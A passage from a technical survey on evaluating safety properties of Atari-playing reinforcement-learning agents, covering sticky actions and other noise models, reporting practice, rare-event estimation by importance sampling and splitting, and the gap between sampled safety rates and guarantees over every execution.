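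Sticky actions add randomness throughout the run. *First return, then explore* (2020), which presents the game-playing method Go-Explore, defends them as an imitation of human timing errors, such as pressing a button slightly too early or too late, or holding it too long. Atari games were designed for people, so a good player should cope with such errors. The same argument applies to many safety properties, since a person with imperfect timing can still keep a gun from overheating. The paper tests Go-Explore with sticky actions and no-op starts together, in case no-ops add difficulties that sticky actions do not.

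An agent can usually leave a margin for sticky actions, for instance by firing less. When it has no way to prepare, one can fairly object that the test penalizes it for something the emulator did. Random actions are harder to guard against. Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) observe that in Q\*bert the player is at the edge of the board about half the time, where a random push in the wrong direction loses a life. If the property is "don't lose a life", a test with random actions may mostly measure how often the emulator pushes the player off.

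Random frame skips change only how long each action lasts. The agent can't react until the current action ends, but its next action always takes effect immediately. Machado and colleagues consider this immediate effect a drawback because no human player has perfect reactions.

### What noise does to a memorising agent

Hausknecht and Stone compared three kinds of noise on two agents produced by NEAT, a method that evolves neural networks. One, the memorising agent, evolved on deterministic games. The other, the randomised agent, evolved with a random action in 0.5% of frames, which made it weaker in deterministic games but more tolerant of noise. Hausknecht and Stone ran both agents on all 61 games that ALE then supported and put the scores on a common scale.

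A random wait of 0 to 499 frames changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. The wait also considerably lowered the randomised agent's scores. Random actions drastically reduced the memorising agent's scores even at a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the first random action comes after about 200 frames on average, or just over three seconds, and from then on the memorised sequence may no longer fit the game. Repeating the agent's actions at random was just as effective against the memorising agent and had very little effect on the randomised one.

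Hausknecht and Stone preferred random repeats because they wanted noise that hurts memorising agents but not others. This is a sensible criterion for a benchmark of learning but a questionable one for measuring safety. If people will start the game at unpredictable moments, a safety test should include those moments even if every agent does badly from them.

Hausknecht and Stone's result for long waits is also hard to reconcile with the later statement by Machado and colleagues, including Hausknecht, that initial no-ops have no effect in Freeway. Freeway was one of the 61 games in the earlier experiment, though the much longer waits used there might explain the difference. Either way, researchers should check that different no-op counts produce different games before treating 30 starts as 30 separate tests.

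The Brute, the memorising program that exploits ALE's determinism, is a more extreme case. It stores every history of actions and screens it has seen in a tree, and works backwards through the tree to estimate the value of each action. It then follows the best known path, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. In a deterministic game, trying an action once after a given history is enough to learn exactly what it does there. With sticky actions, the same choices lead to different histories, so the Brute keeps reaching histories that are not in its tree.

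Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames in each setting. The table shows each agent's average score over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
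| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix, and DQN lost 11%. A third method, which learns from hand-designed features of the screen, lost between 1% and 19% depending on the game.

Machado and colleagues trained a new agent for each setting, so the DQN column shows that DQN can learn to play with sticky actions. It doesn't show how an agent trained without sticky actions would perform if they were added afterwards. Hausknecht and Stone's experiment comes closer to testing that, because their agents had already evolved before the test.

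Other comparisons have the same limit. In *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training such agents, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and Rainbow, although Rainbow's score in Space Invaders rose. Rainbow outscored DQN with and without them. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still beat the human baseline with sticky actions in both training and testing, but it did worse than without them. The paper suggests that much of the gap came from the implementation, in which part of the agent learned from the actions it had chosen instead of those the emulator had executed. A stickiness of 0.25 can therefore be easier or harder depending on whether the agent has access to the executed action.

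### Noise in the game itself

Sticky actions, random actions and frame skips all act through the joystick. *STORI* adds other kinds of uncertainty to four games: Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and BankHeist. Its classification has five types:

1. The emulator may execute a different action from the one the agent chose.
2. Events in the game may happen at random, whatever the player does.
3. The game may change partway through a run.
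4. The agent may have to work out the state from a screen that contains the necessary information, as in ordinary Atari games.
5. Information may be missing from the screen altogether.

For the first type, *STORI* gives a formula that it labels "sticky actions":

$$C(\tilde a \mid a) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{I}\{\tilde a = a\} + \alpha\,u(\tilde a)$$

Here $C$ is the probability of executing $\tilde a$ when the agent chose $a$, the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is a distribution over actions. The formula does not depend on the previous action, so it describes random replacement rather than sticky actions. The experiments also used random replacement, with a probability of 0.3.

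In BankHeist, the researchers drew the random replacement actions from a shorter list with fewer "fire" actions, because the player could otherwise die from a bomb it had just dropped. This was a reasonable way to keep the game playable, but it would directly raise the safety rate for a property such as "don't lose a life". Because of this choice alone, two reports that both describe their noise as "30% random actions" could give very different safety rates.

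*STORI* tested DreamerV3 and STORM, another algorithm that learns a model of the game. The researchers trained each for 100,000 steps on each version of a game, with three random seeds, and then tested it on 100 games. The table gives average scores.

| Game | Algorithm | Ordinary game | Random actions | Random events | Change during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | DreamerV3 | 61 | 9 | 14 | 15 |
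| Breakout | STORM | 24 | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| Boxing | DreamerV3 | 84 | 39 | 43 | 42 |
| Boxing | STORM | 86 | 29 | 55 | 22 |
| Gopher | DreamerV3 | 3,235 | 1,137 | 11,334 | 2,191 |
| Gopher | STORM | 3,812 | 1,304 | 951 | 2,315 |
| BankHeist | DreamerV3 | 562 | 198 | 664 | 683 |
| BankHeist | STORM | 1,016 | 128 | 468 | 268 |

Random actions lowered the score in all eight rows. The other two changes had less consistent effects and sometimes reversed the algorithms' ranking. In BankHeist, STORM scored higher than DreamerV3 in the ordinary game but lower in all three altered versions. With only three seeds, many of these differences are uncertain. DreamerV3's score of 11,334 in Gopher has a standard deviation of 14,761, and *STORI* attributes the high score to a quirk in how the altered game cancels rewards.

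An agent can score well under noise without being able to handle the noise. When BankHeist's city blocks were invisible most of the time, DreamerV3 scored 850 and STORM scored 43. DreamerV3 had learned to stay near the city gates and rob the banks close to them, so it rarely needed to see the blocks.

*STORI* warns that robustness to one type of uncertainty doesn't guarantee robustness to another. But its experiments trained and tested each agent on the same version of the game, so they show only that an algorithm can learn well under one type and badly under another. Determining whether a trained agent's robustness carries over would require training it under one type and testing it under the others.

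*STORI* also concludes that learned models badly underestimate randomness, but a mismatch of scale could explain the gap it reports in one test. Such an underestimate would matter for methods that estimate safety by sampling futures from a learned model, as Goodall and Belardinelli do. In the test, the researchers repeated a single action for 1,000 steps in BankHeist. Adding random events raised the variance of the game's states by 299, while the variance that DreamerV3 predicted rose by only 0.00465. The figures have no units. If the game's pixels ran from 0 to 255 and the model's from 0 to 1, the game's increase on the model's scale would be $299/255^2 \approx 0.0046$, almost exactly what DreamerV3 predicted.

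### From scores to violations

All of these Atari comparisons measured scores, and a small change in score can come with a large change in safety. In Freeway, the score counts successful road crossings, and a car that hits the player only knocks it back. DQN averaged 32.2 without sticky actions and 31.6 with them. That difference could come from an agent that used to avoid every car and now gets hit once in most games, in which case its safety rate for the property "don't get hit by a car" would have fallen from 100% to nearly zero. The Brute's average of 0.0 would be compatible with perfect safety if the player never stepped into the road.

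Noise can raise the score while lowering the safety rate. Machado and colleagues note that agents often score higher when they take occasional random actions. One possible reason, from Keen Technologies' notes, is that an agent that always takes its preferred action can get stuck forever in a game that begins only when the player presses "fire". A stuck agent scores nothing and never loses a life. A few random actions start the game, and the agent can then score points and lose lives.

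A robotics experiment gives some idea of how differently reward and falls can respond to randomness. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains a simulated running robot with a recovery controller that can take over when the robot is in danger of falling, and repeats the training with different amounts of random noise added to every action. At a noise level of 0.05, rewards and falls both stayed within the variation between seeds. At 0.10, average reward was 39% lower than without noise, and falls rose from 164 to 388. At 0.20, reward was 60% lower and falls had increased tenfold, to 1,659. The spread between seeds was very large, but on these averages, anyone looking only at reward would have badly underestimated the increase in falls.

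Recent work on Atari safety hasn't compared violation rates across noise models. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli report violation rates in Seaquest for two properties, averaged over five seeds, but they compare training methods. One property requires the player to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Thirty steps last two seconds if the agent acts every fourth frame and half a second if it acts every frame, so changing the frame skip can change the property itself.

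*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) also measured reward, using a robot that moves a real joystick while a camera films a small screen. The game runs in ALE on a small computer, not on the original console. The system takes about 165 milliseconds, or roughly ten frames, to respond, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. This delay is similar to a typical human reaction time. Sticky actions at the usual setting delay a new action by only a third of a frame on average, so they imitate imprecise timing but not slow reactions.

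The difference matters because agents vary in how well they tolerate delay. According to Keen Technologies, whose researchers built the robot, most older algorithms that learn without a model of the game get gradually worse as the delay grows. Many newer, higher-scoring ones fail because their predictions depend on actions taking effect at once. An agent could therefore have a high safety rate with sticky actions and a very low one when it plays through a camera and a joystick.

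Javed and colleagues also trained agents on one robot for six hours and then tested them on a second robot of the same design. The agents scored worse on the second robot in all six games. In Pong, the agent moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The difference between two robots persists from game to game, so a thousand games on one robot would give a precise safety rate for that robot but could still be misleading about another.

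### What to report, and what to test

Studies that use the same kinds of noise often choose different settings. *Deep SPI* (2025) uses a stickiness of 0.3 instead of the usual 0.25. With a frame skip of 4, this means the emulator ignores an entire decision once in 123 attempts, compared with once in 256 at 0.25. The agent also begins after 60 no-op frames, but the paper doesn't make clear whether this is a random wait of up to 60 frames or a fixed wait of 60, which would add no variation.

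For someone else to compare or repeat a safety rate, the report needs to state:

1. The version of ALE, the environment's name, and the game's mode and difficulty.
2. The range of no-op starts and the probability of each, or the complete list of human starts. It should also state whether frames before the agent takes over count towards the time limit.
3. The stickiness, the frame skip, and the rate of any random actions, together with the list from which they come. The report should add whether the agent can tell which action the emulator executed.
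4. The noise in the agent's training, and whether the agent samples its actions or always takes the most probable one.
5. The set of actions available to the agent. Toromanoff and colleagues trace one failure to reproduce a Breakout result to two versions of the standard library, which offered different actions.
6. The time limit in frames, and whether a run ends when the player loses a life or only at game over.
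7. The program that labels states as unsafe, the number of runs and the number that were safe.

The Farama Foundation's documentation already asks researchers to report the stickiness and how they chose the action set. Clary and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of a trained agent's results instead of a single number. For no-op starts, researchers could publish whether the agent was safe from each start. Readers who think some starts are more likely than others could then recalculate the rate.

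The missing experiment would measure one trained agent's safety rate on one property, such as Assault:overheat, under every noise model without further training. *Rainbow* (2017) did something similar for scores, testing saved agents for 200 games with no-op starts and 200 with human starts. For safety, a researcher could run every no-op start and every human start on a fixed list, then sample 1,000 runs each for sticky actions, random frame skips and random actions. At that sample size, a standard test would distinguish true rates of 95% and 90% about 99% of the time.

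It would be better to test several levels of each kind of noise than one, because no amount of random action obviously corresponds to a stickiness of 0.25. The researcher should also repeat the tests with two agents, one trained with sticky actions and one trained without them. If the agent trained with sticky actions is safer only when tested with them, it has adapted to that particular noise. If it is also safer under the other noise models, it has probably learned from sticky actions to leave a wider margin for error. At five minutes per run, 1,000 runs take at most 83 hours of game time.

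## Finding violations too rare to show up in a sample

An agent that overheats its gun in one run out of 10,000 has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without a violation. A test with no violations puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show how far below that limit the true rate is.

Playing more runs is an expensive remedy. If $q$ is the failure rate, an estimate from $m$ ordinary runs has a relative error of about

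$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{qm}}$$

*Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, uses this relationship to explain why plain sampling fails for rare events. When $q$ is 1 in 10,000, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about a million runs, or up to nine and a half years of game time.

Missing rare violations is a serious problem for plain sampling, but researchers can instead devote most of the test to dangerous runs and then correct the result for oversampling them.

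### Making dangerous runs more common

Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the noise model so that dangerous runs happen more often. Each unsafe run then gets a weight, called the likelihood ratio:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{probability of run } i \text{ under the real noise model}}{\text{probability of run } i \text{ under the altered one}}$$

With $Y_i = 1$ for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one, the estimated failure rate is

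$$\hat q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i Y_i$$

If altering the model makes an unsafe run 100 times more common, that run counts as a hundredth of a violation. The estimate equals the true failure rate on average, as long as every unsafe run possible under the real model is also possible under the altered one.

The ratio is easy to compute for an Atari game. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) shows that in sequential systems generally, the environment's rules and the agent's choices contribute the same factors to both probabilities, so these cancel. Only the factors for the random draws that the researcher altered remain.

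Suppose a run of Assault contains one dangerous moment. The agent stops firing, and its gun overheats only if the emulator repeats "fire" for the next ten frames. At the usual stickiness of 0.25, the probability is $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million. If the researcher raises the stickiness to 0.75 for those ten frames, the gun overheats in 5.6% of runs. Each repeat is now three times as likely as it should be, so an unsafe run has a weight of $(1/3)^{10}$, or 1 in 59,049. The correction is exact:

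$$0.75^{10} \times (1/3)^{10} = 0.25^{10}$$

With 1,000 runs, the relative error is about 13%. Plain sampling would need about 63 million runs for the same accuracy.

According to the *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual* for version 0.6 (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2018), a new stickiness takes effect only after ALE loads the game again, so a researcher can't raise it for ten frames in the middle of a run. One workaround is to set ALE's stickiness to 0 and have the test program make the draws, sending the previous action again whenever a draw sticks.

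### How a poor choice ruins the estimate

The Assault example works because the researcher altered only the ten frames that mattered. Suppose the researcher instead raised the stickiness slightly, from 0.25 to 0.30, in all 18,000 frames. The weight of a run is then a product of 18,000 ratios, each 0.83 for a draw that sticks and 1.07 for one that doesn't. The average weight over all possible runs is still 1, but a typical run has a weight of about $10^{-50}$. The average depends on runs with enormous weights, which are far too rare to appear in any test. The estimated failure rate will be practically zero even if many of the test runs contain violations.

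A researcher can also alter the noise model in a way that makes one kind of violation more common but another rarer. Suppose an agent has two ways of overheating its gun, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run. The altered noise model makes the first happen in 10% of runs but the second in only one run in a million. A test of 1,000 runs will find about 100 violations of the first kind, each with a weight of 0.001, and almost certainly none of the second. The estimated failure rate will then be about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. Its standard error, calculated from the same runs, is only about 10% of the estimate, so the researcher can't detect the underestimate from the results. In about one in a thousand such tests, a violation of the second kind occurs, and its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 10%.

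*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) demonstrates it on a test problem with three separate failure regions, where a method that missed the third gave a clearly biased estimate.

A partial remedy is to play some of the runs, say one in ten, under the real noise model and compute every run's weight using the mixture of the two models. No run is then more than ten times rarer in the test than in reality, so no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a limit to put a confidence bound on a rare failure probability. The test program has to choose between the two models once per run, because if it chose again at every frame, the limit would apply to each frame's weight separately and their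 product could still exceed 10.

The mixture prevents wildly high estimates, but it does little to reveal a danger the researcher has overlooked. In the example with two kinds of violation, the second kind would still have only about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 runs.

### Restarting from close calls

Importance splitting leaves the noise model unchanged. It divides the path to a violation into stages and plays many continuations from the runs that get through each one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. In Assault, the stages could be rising levels of the heat bar, with overheating as the last:

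1. Play 1,000 runs from the start. Whenever a run reaches the first level, save its complete state and stop. Discard the runs that end without reaching it.
2. Record the share of runs that reached the level.
3. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, chosen at random, with fresh random draws. Save the state of each run that reaches the next level.
4. Repeat until the last stage, and multiply the recorded shares.

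The product estimates the failure rate because a run can overheat the gun only by passing every level on the way:

$$q = P_1 \times P_2 \times \dots \times P_K$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that a run that has reached level $k-1$ goes on to reach level $k$. Each $P_k$ can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample even when $q$ is tiny.

Suppose there are four stages, each with a probability of 0.1, so that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the stages are independent and each has 1,000 partial runs, the relative error is about

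$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 0.19$$

Plain sampling needs about 278,000 full runs to do as well. The exact number of stages matters little in this idealised case, as long as there are enough.

| Stages | Probability of passing each | Total runs for a 19% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 0.0001 | 278,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 4,000 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 3,800 |

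*SCARCE* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical target for each stage. With a fixed number of runs per stage, the total number of runs then grows with the logarithm of $1/q$, whereas in plain sampling it grows with $1/q$. Adding two stages to the example extends it to a failure rate of one in a million, but raises the total to 6,000 partial runs and the relative error to 23%.

In real games, however, some saved states are more dangerous than others. Suppose 100 runs pass the first stage, and each has a 1% chance of reaching a state that can lead to overheating. There is a 37% chance that none of the saved states can lead to overheating, in which case the estimate is zero however many continuations the researcher plays. Continuations from the same state also share a history, so 1,000 continuations provide less information than 1,000 separate runs. A researcher can measure the real error by repeating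 the whole procedure several times and comparing the results.

Choosing good stages requires ranking states by how likely they are to lead to a violation. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) calls such a ranking an importance function. The heat bar is an obvious choice for Assault, but Giacobbe and colleagues' program only detects overheating and would need an extension to read the bar. The bar alone may not be enough, because a hot gun is more dangerous while the emulator is still executing "fire" than after the agent has stopped firing. Earlier methods have a similar weakness. They work poorly when the rare event depends on unusual timing, so the paper includes timers in the importance function.

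Getting close to a violation is harder to define for "don't lose a life". Badly placed levels can also waste most of the effort, since the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on them, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026).

### Saving the game without its random numbers

Splitting works only if copies of the same saved state can play out differently. The manual by Machado and colleagues describes two functions for copying a game. `cloneState` leaves out the random number generator's state, so each restored copy gets new sticky-action draws, while `cloneSystemState` includes it, so every restored copy gets the same draws. With a deterministic agent, ten copies made with `cloneSystemState` would produce the same continuation ten times, and counting them as ten separate runs would badly overstate the precision of the estimate.

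Since version 0.7, `cloneState` has had an `include_rng` option that sets whether the saved state includes the state of the random number generator, according to the Farama Foundation's release notes. The wrapper in Farama's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env* leaves it out by default. That default suits splitting, but replaying a violation exactly requires including the generator's state.

That wrapper draws random frame skips from its own generator, outside ALE, and neither kind of copy saves that generator. Copies that run one after another will normally get different skips, but copies in separate processes could get identical ones if each process starts from the same seed. A simple check is to restore one state several times and confirm that the continuations differ.

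If a deterministic agent's runs vary only in their starting state, splitting would repeat the same run from each saved state. After the no-op start, fresh random numbers change nothing, so the chance that a continuation ends in a violation is either 0 or 1.

A researcher can play every start if there are only 30, but with many thousands of human starts, importance sampling can still help by choosing the dangerous-looking ones more often. Splitting also becomes useful again if the agent samples its actions, because the copies can then diverge even without sticky actions.

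### Tests on learned agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) is an early demonstration of directed sampling on learned agents. The researchers tested two agents, one driving a car in the racing simulator TORCS and one controlling a humanoid in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained a model to predict how likely an agent was to fail from given starting conditions. They then tested the agent more often from conditions with a high predicted chance of failure, and used likelihood ratios to correct the estimated failure rate for this oversampling.

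A good agent fails so rarely that a model meant to predict its failures has almost nothing to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained their model on the failures of related but less robust agents, which let them reuse data from the agent's own training. Their method found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than plain sampling, in minutes to hours instead of days. Plain sampling could miss failures entirely, sometimes even when it used as much computation as training the agent.

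The speed depends on strong and weak agents failing in similar situations. If the strong agent has a weakness that the weak agents lack, the model may rate the starts that expose it as safe, and the estimate will be based on too few of them. Splitting was not an obvious alternative, because it needs a measure of how close an agent came to failing, and the tests recorded only whether it failed.

It is also possible to favour risky starts too much. Suppose start $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in normal use and the agent fails from there with probability $f(x)$. If the outcome from each start is random, the most accurate test chooses starts in proportion to

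$$p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

If two starts are equally common but one is 100 times as risky, the test should include the riskier one only 10 times as often. Less risky starts still produce some violations, and those violations would have very large weights if the test almost never included such starts.

Later methods alter the randomness throughout a run, which is closer to what sticky actions require. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the probabilities at each step according to the current state. Its estimates were more accurate than those of several other methods on a simulated control task. Delecki and colleagues train a neural network to choose the disturbances and report better estimates than plain sampling on four systems. One was a pendulum that had to stay upright despite random pushes. It never fell in 200 ordinary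 runs, while the trained sampler produced falls in both directions. But simple written rules controlled the pendulum, so this example doesn't show how the method performs on a learned policy.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to learned robot policies, mainly to collect failures for further training. They note that uniform sampling finds fewer failures as a policy improves. They also warn that importance weights can become large when a test concentrates heavily on a few scenarios or multiplies ratios over many steps. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses similar methods to measure very low error rates in language models.

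None of these studies used Atari games. An Atari test would have some advantages, because the researcher knows the exact probability of every sticky-action draw and can restart the game from any frame. The main difficulty would be the length of the runs, since the weights would multiply over 18,000 frames.

### Finding a violation and estimating how often it happens

A researcher can show that not every execution is safe without estimating a probability. One unsafe run is enough, however it was found, as long as the noise model allows it. A search program can therefore choose every sticky-action draw itself and ignore the likelihood ratios. In their review of tests for neural policies, Mazouni and colleagues describe genetic algorithms that repeatedly modify and combine the most promising test cases, keeping those that make the policy fail, until the testing budget runs out.

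The results of such a search can't give a safety rate. If 80 of 1,000 test cases end in a violation, the 8% depends on the search program as much as on the agent. The researcher also can't calculate the rate from the probability of an unsafe run that the search found. At a stickiness of 0.25, any typical pattern of 18,000 draws has a probability of about $10^{-4400}$, whether the run is safe or not. The failure rate is the sum of these probabilities over all unsafe patterns, and finding one unsafe pattern doesn't show how many others there are.

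A search that finds no violation is also hard to interpret, because it may have missed the executions that contain one. Unlike safe runs sampled under the real noise model, it doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate.

A successful search can still make estimation easier. If it finds that ten repeats of "fire" at a certain moment overheat the gun, the researcher knows which draws to make more common. But Delecki and colleagues note that searches tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe one. A sampling plan built around that failure could miss the others, so some runs should come from the real noise model.

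## Why a safety rate is not a guarantee over all executions

An agent that overheats its gun in one run out of a million has a safety rate of 99.9999%, but it isn't guaranteed to avoid overheating, because a guarantee must hold in every execution. Making overheating a thousand times rarer would raise the safety rate, but some executions would still be unsafe.

### The two claims in symbols

Let $E$ be the set of executions that are possible for an agent under a given noise model and time limit. Write $w(e)$ for the probability of execution $e$, and let $z(e)$ be 1 if $e$ is safe and 0 if it is not. The universal guarantee is

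$$z(e) = 1 \ \text{ for every } e \in E$$

and the claim that the safety rate is at least $p$ is

$$\sum_{e \in E} w(e)\, z(e) \ge p$$

The weights $w$ appear only in the claim about the rate. The guarantee depends on which executions are possible and on nothing else.

For example, a stickiness of 0.01 and a stickiness of 0.9 allow the same executions, because under both the emulator may or may not repeat the previous action at any frame. Suppose an agent stops firing when ten unwanted repeats of "fire" would overheat its gun. Each time it stops, the chance of overheating is about one in a million at a stickiness of 0.25, six in a million at 0.3 and one in a thousand at 0.5. The agent has no guarantee of safety over all executions at any of these settings, because the dangerous execution remains possible unless the stickiness is exactly 0.

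Logicians write the two claims by applying different operators to the same property. In the notation of the lecture slides *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2018), $\Box\,\text{safe}$ means "always safe". The guarantee is $\forall\Box\,\text{safe}$, where $\forall$ means "on all paths", and the claim about the rate is $P_{\ge p}(\Box\,\text{safe})$.

### Safe in 99% of runs, with 95% confidence

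A test result usually contains two percentages. Suppose a developer samples 299 runs, finds them all safe, and reports with 95% confidence that the agent is at least 99% safe. The 99% means that at most one in a hundred of the agent's runs is unsafe. The 95% is a measure of the test's reliability, since an agent with a safety rate below 99% would pass less than 5% of the time. Goodall and Belardinelli use separate symbols for these ideas, with $\varepsilon$ for the probability of a violation that they tolerate and $\delta$ for the probability that they draw a wrong conclusion from their sample.

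More testing can raise the confidence without raising the rate. After 459 safe runs, the developer can claim a safety rate of at least 99% with 99% confidence, and after 1,375 safe runs, the same claim with 99.9999% confidence. Even if the developer were certain that the agent is safe in 99% of runs, one run in a hundred could still be unsafe.

A sample with no unsafe executions therefore doesn't prove that the agent's true safety rate is at least 99%, or that all its executions are safe. The developer may have missed unsafe executions by chance. The exception is a sample that includes every possible execution, like the 30 no-op starts that Giacobbe and colleagues ran one by one.

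When there are few possible executions and their probabilities are known, a sample with no unsafe runs can support the guarantee even if it doesn't cover every execution. For example, if a deterministic agent has 30 equally likely starts, a single unsafe start lowers the safety rate to 29/30, so the rate is either 1 or at most 29/30. A test that puts the rate above 29/30 with 95% confidence therefore supports the guarantee with the same confidence, and 89 safe runs in a row are enough. With sticky actions, the rarest pattern of repeats in a five-minute run has a probability of $0.25^{18000}$, or about $10^{-10837}$, so the same argument would require more than $10^{10837}$ runs.

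### When probability one means every execution

A five-minute game has finitely many possible executions, each with a positive probability. Any unsafe execution lowers the safety rate by its probability, so the rate is exactly 1 if and only if every execution is safe.

There can be infinitely many endless runs, and a particular one can have probability zero. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with two states. From state $s$, the process either stays in $s$ or moves to state $t$ at each step. It eventually reaches $t$ with probability one, but not in every execution, because it could stay in $s$ forever.

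Sticky actions have the same structure. If an agent switches to no-op and keeps choosing it in an endless game, the no-op eventually takes effect with probability one. Yet an execution is still possible in which every draw repeats the earlier action and the no-op never takes effect.

The two claims part in this way for events that must happen eventually, but not for safety properties on a system like the Atari. Katoen proves that "always safe with probability one" and "always safe in every execution" are equivalent even for endless runs. Suppose some execution is unsafe, and let $x_n$ be its first unsafe state. The execution reaches $x_n$ after finitely many steps, and each step has a positive probability, so

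$$\Pr[\text{unsafe}] \ \ge\ P(x_0,x_1)\,P(x_1,x_2)\cdots P(x_{n-1},x_n) \ >\ 0$$

An execution that violates a safety property does so at a definite point. Every execution that begins with the same steps up to that point is also unsafe, whatever happens later, so the safety rate must be below 1. The proof relies on this definite point of violation, which Alpern and Schneider used to define safety. A requirement that something eventually happens has no such point, since an event that hasn't happened yet may still happen.

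The proof also depends on each step having separate outcomes with positive probabilities. If a random push on a robot can have any strength within a range, each exact strength has probability zero, so a fall that requires one exact strength is possible but has probability zero. This problem doesn't arise on the Atari because each sticky-action draw has only two outcomes.

In a finite model, whether an event has probability one depends only on which transitions are possible. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, a 2015 paper on planning, makes this point and adds that probability one is still weaker than success on every path. Katoen's slides show that the exact probabilities can matter when there are infinitely many states. In one of his examples, a random walk returns to the end where it started with probability one if it moves away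 at most half the time, but not if it moves away more often.

*Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi, 2013) states that if agents in a finite decision process can get arbitrarily close to a 100% chance of staying safe forever, then some agent stays safe in every execution. So if no agent can stay safe forever in every execution, no agent's chance of staying safe forever can exceed some fixed limit below 100%.

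### Thirty executions or $2^{18000}$

With no-op starts, a deterministic agent has at most 30 executions. With sticky actions, a five-minute run has $2^{18000}$ possible patterns of repeats, or about $10^{5418}$. This is an upper limit on the number of different games, since a repeat changes nothing when the agent has chosen the same action again. With a frame skip of 4, each of the agent's 4,500 decisions has at most five outcomes: a delay of zero, one, two or three frames, or the loss of the whole decision. There are still up to $5^{4500}$ patterns, or about $10^{3145}$.

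Most of these patterns look alike, with many short streaks of repeats and few long ones. A streak of at least $k$ repeats begins after a draw that doesn't stick, so the expected number in a run is about

$$18{,}000 \times 0.75 \times 0.25^k$$

The table converts this into the share of five-minute runs that contain at least one such streak.

| Repeats in a row | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | almost all |
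| 7 or more | 56% |
| 10 or more | 1.3% |
| 15 or more | 1 in 80,000 |
| 20 or more | 1 in 81 million |

A tester who plays 50 runs has a 52% chance of never seeing ten repeats in a row, so an agent that can't cope with such a streak could easily pass the test. Its true failure rate would be below 1.3%, the chance of a streak in a single run, because a streak does harm only if it begins when the agent is trying to change its action at a dangerous moment.

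### The run that no agent controls

In the longest possible streak, every draw sticks for the whole game, and the emulator never executes an action the agent chooses. After a no-op start, the last executed action is "do nothing", so the player does nothing for five minutes. This execution has a probability of about $10^{-10837}$, but it is possible, and it is the same for every agent.

In one possible execution, the emulator repeats the no-op action for the whole game, whatever the agent chooses. If the player loses a life in that execution, no agent can satisfy "don't lose a life" in every execution. A researcher can check this with a single run of 18,000 no-ops. The check would find no violation in games such as Breakout, where nothing happens until the player presses a button. But once an agent presses the button, the emulator could hold that action for the rest of the game.

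The same reasoning applies to Assault:overheat. If the agent's first action is "fire", the action may take effect on the first draw and be repeated on all 17,999 remaining draws. This execution is unsafe, assuming that holding the button is enough to overheat the gun. The same can happen to an agent that opens with a no-op but fires later, with enough of the game left. Only agents that practically never fire are guaranteed to be safe in every execution, and they can hardly score.

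Under sticky actions, the guarantee therefore can't distinguish a careful agent that fires from a reckless one. This is because the delays can be arbitrarily long, not because there are so many executions. Random frame skips of two, three or four frames also allow about $10^{2988}$ patterns in five minutes, but no action lasts longer than four frames unless the agent chooses it again. An agent that fires only when four more frames of "fire" would be safe doesn't overheat its gun in any of these executions. We can prove this without playing them, provided that the agent follows the rule.

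### Computing the rate from a model

Probabilistic model checking falls between sampling runs and requiring every run to be safe. It computes the safety rate from a model of the possible states and transition probabilities, so the result has no sampling error and needs no confidence level.

Let $V_h(x)$ be the probability of staying safe for $h$ more frames from state $x$. If $x$ is unsafe, $V_h(x) = 0$. If $x$ is safe and no frames remain, $V_0(x) = 1$. Otherwise,

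$$V_h(x) = \sum_{x'} P(x,x')\, V_{h-1}(x')$$

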